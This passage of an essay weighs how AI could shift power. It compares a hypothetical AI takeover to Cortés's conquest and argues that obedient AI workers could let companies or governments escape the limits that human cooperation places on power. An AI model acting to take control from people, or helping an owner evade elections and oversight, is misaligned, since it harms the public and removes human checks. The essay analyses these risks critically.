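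An AI's situation would differ from that of Cortés in important ways. The Aztecs had never heard of Cortés, but modern governments know about his conquest and can test an AI before they rely on it. Unlike Cortés, an AI would also need its opponents to supply it with electricity. The cases are also weak evidence about intelligence, since there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were cleverer than the people they conquered. They are better evidence that experience and divided opponents can outweigh enormous differences in numbers. A few AIs might therefore defeat many people, but a few well-organised people might also keep control of many AIs.

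### Power for the owners

The balance of power could change even if people keep control of AI. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the world. The AIs would then be in much the same position as Trevithick, and the benefits of their work would go to the people or companies that owned them.

An owner of AI labour might gain power as well as money. If power comes from getting many people to cooperate, as Patel says, then those people can limit it by refusing. A company whose 10,000 employees walk out has to negotiate with them, and a ruler whose officials ignore an order has to reconsider it. Obedient machines would remove this limit even if they weren't brilliant, because most of the people a company or government relies on do fairly ordinary jobs. A general strike would threaten almost no one in the economy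 Restrepo describes, where nobody would miss human workers.

Karnofsky also takes this danger seriously, and in the interview with Wiblin he strongly disagrees that everything will be fine if AIs do exactly what people want. Because progress could be very fast, whoever led in AI, or was least cautious with it, might gain a great deal of power, and that person could have terrible values. He sees no reason to assume that power would improve those values.

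How much an AI's owner gained would depend on competition. Suppose a company runs ten million AI workers, each of which produces $50,000 a year more than it costs to run. If nobody else offers comparable workers, the company can keep up to $500 billion a year. If rivals do, and competition forces its margin down to $1,000 per worker, it keeps $10 billion and most of the benefit goes to its customers. Ordinary ability should be hard to monopolise for long, because the price of any fixed level of AI performance has fallen quickly and anyone can download some fairly capable models. The advantage would then pass to whoever owned the most chips, or other things that AI can't easily produce, such as land. One possible outcome in the model by Imas and colleagues is a single giant AI firm, which would be a greater concern if rivals could not enter its market.

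Wealth doesn't automatically bring the power to govern. The British East India Company turned its wealth into that power in Bengal. In 1757 it defeated the province's ruler at Plassey, after his commander Mir Jafar had secretly changed sides, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect the province's taxes. But the company had its own army, and the Mughal empire was in decline. A modern government can tax an AI company, regulate it or take over its data centres.

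Governments may therefore gain the most from owning AI. A state already has legal authority, and with its own AI workforce it would depend on fewer officials, soldiers and taxpayers to exercise it. Voters could still remove its leaders, but only if whoever controlled the AI accepted the election result.
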